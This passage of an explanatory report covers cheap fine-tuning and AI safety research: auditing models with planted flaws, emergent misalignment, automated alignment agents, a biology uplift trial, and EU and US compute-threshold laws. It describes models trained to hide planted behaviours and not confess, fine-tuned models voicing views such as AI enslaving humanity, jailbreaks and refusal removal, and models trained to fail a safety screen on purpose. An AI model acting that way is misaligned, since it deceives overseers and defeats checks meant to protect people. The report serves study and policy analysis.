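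The formula for LoRA gives an idea of the training cost. If the documents average 500 tokens (an assumption), one run covers 20 million tokens:

4 × 70 billion × 20 million = 5.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

5.6 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (449 trillion × 3,600) ≈ 3.5 GPU-hours

At $1.75 an hour, that is about $6. Finding the flaws was harder. An AI agent that knew each model had a planted behaviour questioned the model and made ten guesses at what the behaviour was. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times per model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 investigations. With ordinary chat alone, at least one of the ten guesses was right 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58%. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and then penalised for confessing, the average across tools was 22.2%.

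Fine-tuning can also produce unintended flaws. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary, the fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4o gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humanity, to about 20% of a particular set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none.

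Emergent misalignment can require very little training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner and colleagues, 2025) and a related study as finding that it occurs across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, even with a single LoRA adapter of rank 1. For one of GPT-3's square matrices, such an adapter would have only 24,576 numbers. This makes the effect convenient to study, because researchers can vary one thing at a time and look for the cause in a small set of changes. They still disagree about why the effects of such narrow training spread so widely.

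*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect much less often. Only 2 of 12 open models showed it consistently, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model, each with more than 200 billion parameters. Betley and colleagues had seen it in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, so part of the disagreement may be about what counts as consistent. If the effect does grow with size, cheap experiments on small models will miss some of it. The study also found that models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned. Stopping early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of the task performance, so it is worth testing the copies saved during a run as well as the final one.

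### Automated researchers

Short runs also let AI agents search for fixes. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten faults in small models. The faults included deception, agreeing with users who are wrong, and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

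Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature and the other agents' results, wrote up a method, trained a model of 2 to 7 billion parameters for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200, and sent it to a separate program for scoring. It was not allowed to train on a stronger model's answers. The agents' fees came to about $4 an hour each, and the best result for a fault came from roughly 150 scored methods:

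5 × 48 = 240 agent-hours

240 ÷ 150 = 1.6 hours per method

240 × $4 = $960

Keeping each agent's GPU for the full 48 hours, at an assumed $3 an hour, would add $720 and bring the total to about $11 per method, before scoring costs. Training took less than a third of the 1.6-hour cycle, so each cycle would have taken 1.1 hours even if training had been instant.

The agents reduced all ten faults, and the improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen. According to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score.

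For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety were paid $150 an hour for up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result also benefits from luck, since it is the highest of about 150 noisy scores. Anthropic's most striking figures, 85% of the deception gap closed by agents and 20% by humans, compare the agents' best methods with the average human proposal. Against the best human proposal, the agents' lead was only 20%.

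The fast cycle also made the tests less sensitive. To check each model's general abilities within minutes, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used only 200 or 300 questions per test. Tests of that size reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell with all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, but every method still passed. Anthropic's statement that the agents found fixes "without degrading capabilities" is therefore too strong.

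In a later experiment, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But the agent was optimising its score on that audit, and the released model had also been trained for many other purposes.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner expect harder faults to slow the work down. If a fault appears only after a model has worked on a task for two days, five agents can finish only five attempts in 48 hours, rather than 150 attempts. The agents also need a benchmark to improve on. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that where people have to judge the research themselves, it could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither humans nor agents notice.

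### Eight weeks in a laboratory

A trial with people takes much longer than any of these experiments. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. The study gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

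Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with language models did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%) and usually got further through the steps of each task. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

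The trial makes a very large effect unlikely, but it can't rule out a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group to finish the core tasks, but fewer did, which left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The participants were also beginners working alone, so the result is weak evidence of what a trained biologist could do with the same models.

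The laboratory sessions ran from June 26 to August 22, 2025, and the paper is dated February 18, 2026. On eight GPUs, the billion-token fine-tune priced earlier takes four and a half hours:

sessions: 58 days, or about 310 times as long

first session to publication: 237 days, or about 1,260 times as long

Faster computers would hardly change the first figure, because cells need days to grow and people need time to learn. The trial mostly measured older models, because GPT-5 came out only 15 days before the last session and participants got Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before that session.

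### Flaws learned throughout training

A detection method that works on flaws planted by fine-tuning may fail on flaws that a model acquires in pre-training. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and recognisable part of a model's internal activity, which may make their models easier to audit than models whose flaws developed more diffusely.

Questions about the pre-training data itself need new models. Tice and colleagues compared four versions of the 6.9-billion-parameter model priced earlier, which differed only in their text about AI. One had ordinary web text, one had most discussion of AI removed, and two had ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents showing AI systems behaving either badly or well. Each model then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of invented situations:

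| Pre-training text | Bad choices, main questions | Bad choices, questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a large effect, even in situations the synthetic documents did not cover, while bad examples had a small effect that did not extend to such situations. After the models had the same fine-tuning and were told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on bad examples also did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because fine-tuning can more easily correct behaviour that a model has seen clearly. The questions only test which of two written answers a model prefers, so they don't show how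 it would act with real tools.

Even this study saved money on one of its four models by reusing weights. The ordinary model started from an existing one and needed only the last stage of training, but the other three needed full runs at about $35,000 each. The four models together cost about as much as 1,700 of the $64 fine-tunes.

For some questions, changing only the end of pre-training may be enough. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding the good examples during the last 10%. But timing mattered when Minder and colleagues inserted short moral reflections into the training text. Reflections added only at the end made a model about as resistant to jailbreaks as reflections added from the start, or more so, but did not improve its choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas. On those dilemmas, the advantage of starting early grew from about 4 points in their smaller model to 19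 in the larger. This is weak evidence of a trend because they tested only two sizes, but it is a reason not to assume that late training gives the same result.

### Who gains more from the speed

Testers have far more to cover than a misuser does. Suppose there are ten capable base models, two dangerous subjects and five promising ways to train. Testing every combination requires 100 fine-tuned models, and each new base model adds ten more. At a few thousand dollars per model, a government or a large company could afford the training. But it could not run a trial like Hong and colleagues' on all 100 models, because that would take more than 15,000 participants. It has to rely on automatic tests and choose a few models for closer study.

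Testers also fall behind new model releases while they work. Wallace and colleagues could not include two rival open-weight models, Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2, in the external biology tests of gpt-oss because both came out after the analysis was finished.

A misuser needs only one of the 100 to work, but has to find out which one. In cybersecurity, a program can check this within minutes. In biology, the misuser faces the same slow laboratory work as the people in the trial, and faster fine-tuning saves almost none of it. Faster fine-tuning therefore helps a misuser much more in cybersecurity than in biology.

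The speed of fine-tuning seems to favour testers before an open release, provided that the developer does the tests and acts on them, and misusers afterwards. A developer can start worst-case fine-tuning before anyone outside has the weights, and can withhold the weights if the result is bad. After the release, a misuser can keep trying new methods for as long as the model remains useful.

Trials with people are too slow to make full use of that advantage. If an open-weight model matches a closed one about four months after the closed model's release, a trial that starts on release day and takes 237 days to publish comes out almost four months too late. The sessions would fit within the four months, since they took 58 days, but analysis and publication took the other 179. A team could just about finish in time if it arranged the laboratory and recruited participants in advance, and gave developers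 its first results within two months of the last session.

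## Whether compute thresholds catch fine-tuned models

Several AI laws assign duties to developers based on the compute used to train a model. A developer can estimate this compute before training begins, with the formula used above to price a run. But a small fine-tuning run adds little to the total, even when it changes what the model can do.

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning the company that develops the model and brings it to the EU market under its own name. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, meaning the large-scale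 risks of the most advanced models. Its provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. It chose compute anyway because it combines model size and the amount of data in a single number, and providers can estimate it fairly easily. The guidelines allow exceptions for models that meet both conditions but can do only a narrow task. For example, a model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP.

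### The one-third rule

Under European Commission guidelines quoted by PYMNTS, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission judges this case by case, but generally presumes such a change if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

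The European Commission still stated this rule on a question-and-answer page in late April 2026. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and the guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

Take an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens, and a company that fine-tunes all of it on a billion tokens:

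pre-training: 6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

threshold: 2.9 × 10²⁴ ÷ 3 ≈ 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP

fine-tuning: 6 × 32 billion × 1 billion ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP

The fine-tune uses one 15,000th of the original compute, or one 5,000th of the threshold. It costs about $210 at the GH200 speed and price used earlier. To reach the threshold, the company would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, which would cost about $1 million.

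Even then, the European Commission would only require it to document the changes and the new training data. The total compute would still be well below 10²⁵ FLOP, so the presumption of systemic risk would not apply, and neither would the resulting duty to evaluate the model.

Some projects cross the threshold. According to Cursor's figures, the further training behind Composer 2 took three times the compute used to train its base model, which is nine times the threshold.

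A company fine-tuning a model may not know how much compute the original model took. If it can't estimate the figure either, it should use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model, according to *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a guide from the law firm Freshfields. These fallbacks are usually stricter than the true threshold because they are based on the least compute that normally puts a model in its class. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the fallback would be 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, about 29 times lower than the true threshold. The billion-token fine-tune would still use about 170 times less compute than the fallback.

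The fallback could matter for a larger project such as Thomson, which took about 88,000 GPU-hours. If those GPUs averaged the 449 trillion FLOP per second assumed above, they performed about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP in total, four times the fallback for a model without systemic risk. A third of the compute Alibaba used for the base model may well be more than that. Whether Thomson Reuters would be presumed a provider in the EU could then depend on how well it can estimate Alibaba's compute.

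The rule doesn't apply to the original developer. Any later training it does, including fine-tuning for a special purpose, is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). If the developer of the 32-billion-parameter model trained it on another 5 trillion tokens, the developer would keep its existing duties and have to update its documentation, whereas an outside company doing the same training would become a provider.

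### Three US state laws

California's SB 53 (2025) has applied since January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois' SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, phases in during 2027 and 2028. All three laws cover "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Foundation models are broadly trained models that people can adapt to many tasks. At the speed and price above, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $108 million.

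The 32-billion-parameter model was trained with about 1/35 of the compute at this threshold, so these laws cover neither the model nor its fine-tuned versions. Only a handful of models exceed the threshold today, though Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Epoch AI counted at least 201 models covered by the EU's lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

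All three states add the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original run. A developer that pre-trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then spends 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning therefore has a frontier model. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) warns developers about this case.

It is less clear what happens when two companies share the work. In California and New York, a frontier developer is someone who trained a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" the required compute. That suggests that only a company's own compute counts. But both laws also count the original training run when a developer modifies "a preceding foundation model", and don't specify that the same developer must have made it. The two readings give different answers:

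| Case | Frontier developer if only own compute counts | Frontier developer if the base model's compute also counts |
|---|---|---|
| A trains with 9 × 10²⁵, then adds 2 × 10²⁵ | A | A |
| A trains with 9 × 10²⁵, B adds 2 × 10²⁵ | nobody | B |
| A trains with 1.2 × 10²⁶, B fine-tunes with 10²¹ | A | A and B |

The California and New York texts seem to read more naturally as counting only a company's own compute, but that reading leaves nobody responsible in the second case. The Illinois law omits the words about what the person has used and refers to anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets" the specification. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) treats the thresholds in all three laws as materially identical, so the difference in wording may not matter.

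In May 2026, Illinois Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed a draft *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), under which an unaffiliated person who modified a frontier model could be the frontier developer of the new version, and the original developer would not be. The modifier still had to meet the compute requirement, and the draft would not have settled whose compute to count. The enacted law doesn't contain the clause.

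Lawyers therefore give cautious advice. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models as outside New York's law, but the list doesn't mention fine-tuning. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether the law covers them.

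The states also treat a developer's own later training differently from the EU. A frontier developer must publish a new transparency report before it deploys a "substantially modified version" of its model. If the developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million, the report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. The states don't define "substantially" by a compute figure, but each large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

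Earlier proposals would have covered more modified models. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, set a separate threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations for fine-tuning a covered model, according to the California State Assembly. That much compute still costs about $32 million. New York's original act also covered any model trained on a frontier model's output, a method called distillation. This provision could have covered cheap models, but legislators removed it in the 2026 amendments.

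### What a lower threshold would change

A compute threshold misses dangerous modifications that use little compute. Within 30 GPU-hours of fine-tuning, Evo 2 regained some of what its developers had left out, and removing a model's refusals also takes little compute. Even an expensive attempt can stay below the EU's threshold. At the prices used earlier for gpt-oss, an attacker with $1 million could buy only 16 to 32% of the GPU-hours that OpenAI used to train the model. California's legislature acknowledged part of the problem in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

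The argument for a high threshold is that nearly all fine-tuning is harmless. To catch the $210 fine-tune, the EU would have to lower its threshold from a third of the original compute to less than a 15,000th. That would also catch companies adapting the same model to insurance claims or customer emails. People had made hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters by 2023. Requiring the $10,000 expert evaluation in the invented budget for 100,000 fine-tuned models would cost their makers $1 billion in total. Opposition to wider coverage also affected California's SB 53, which legislators narrowed in several ways, including by excluding models below the compute threshold, according to the California State Assembly.

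Defenders also point out that the base model's developer already has duties. This argument is strong for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, if the developer tests fine-tuned copies as well as the version it releases, but much weaker for the 32-billion-parameter model. The provider of an open-source model without systemic risk can be exempt even from the technical documentation requirements, and mainly has to publish a summary of the training data and follow a copyright policy. Unless the Commission intervenes, the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models require neither that provider nor the company fine-tuning the model to test it for dangerous capabilities.

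Lowering the one-third threshold wouldn't close this gap by itself, because most of the additional companies would only have to document their changes, and someone who intends harm would ignore that duty. A lower threshold would mostly affect companies that obey the law. Its main safety benefit would come from companies that make a model more dangerous without noticing, and they would need to test the model to find out.

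### Testing what a modified model can do

Regulators could instead classify models by capability, as the EU already can for its most serious category. The European Commission may designate a model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It could designate a fine-tuned model this way regardless of the compute used. But a model that is mediocre in general and dangerous in one subject might not qualify, and someone has to notice a model before the Commission can designate it. The guidelines also mention benchmarks as a possible future way to decide which models are general-purpose.

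President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary federal review of new frontier models. According to Crowell & Moring, the order sets no compute threshold and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models to cover.

California's Department of Technology must recommend, by January 1, 2027 and annually after that, whether to change the definitions in SB 53. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the definitions are to apply, and whether outsiders can verify who is covered. Compute thresholds do better on the first two points, since a capability score exists only after training and depends on the test. Capability tests can do better on verification, because anyone can test an open-weight model, but outsiders often can't find out how much compute went into it.

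Deciding who should run the tests is harder. A company that fine-tunes a model knows what it changed and can test it immediately, but it may lack expertise in biology or cybersecurity and has a reason to prefer a low score. Sending the hazardous test questions to thousands of companies would also make leaks likely, and leaked questions soon end up in training data. The base model's developer has better tests but usually doesn't know who has modified an open-weight model. Public institutes such as AISI and CAISI are more independent and already test open-weight models, but they could closely examine only a small share of the modified ones.

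Illinois' new auditors would not fill this role. From 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the act, but the auditor does not have to test modified models. Latham & Watkins also expects few qualified auditors at first.

Automatic tests could give a first answer within hours, whereas a laboratory trial takes months. Khalil and Mourad's test of 100 questions took about one GPU-hour per model. At $1.75 per GPU-hour, screening 100,000 modified models this way would cost about $175,000, compared with $1 billion for expert evaluation. Testing larger models or running cybersecurity tests with many steps would cost more. A screen this short would also miss small changes, and it would catch careless modifications more reliably than deliberate ones, because a developer could train a model to fail it on purpose.

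A practical rule would probably limit even this screening to cases where the risk is higher, such as fine-tuning on hazardous biology or cyberattacks. For everything else, companies could rely on the base model developer's tests if the developer had done worst-case fine-tuning before release and published how much compute and what kind of data it used, and if the companies stayed within those limits. The developer would need to rerun the tests from time to time, because newer training methods may produce a more capable model from the same weights and compute.
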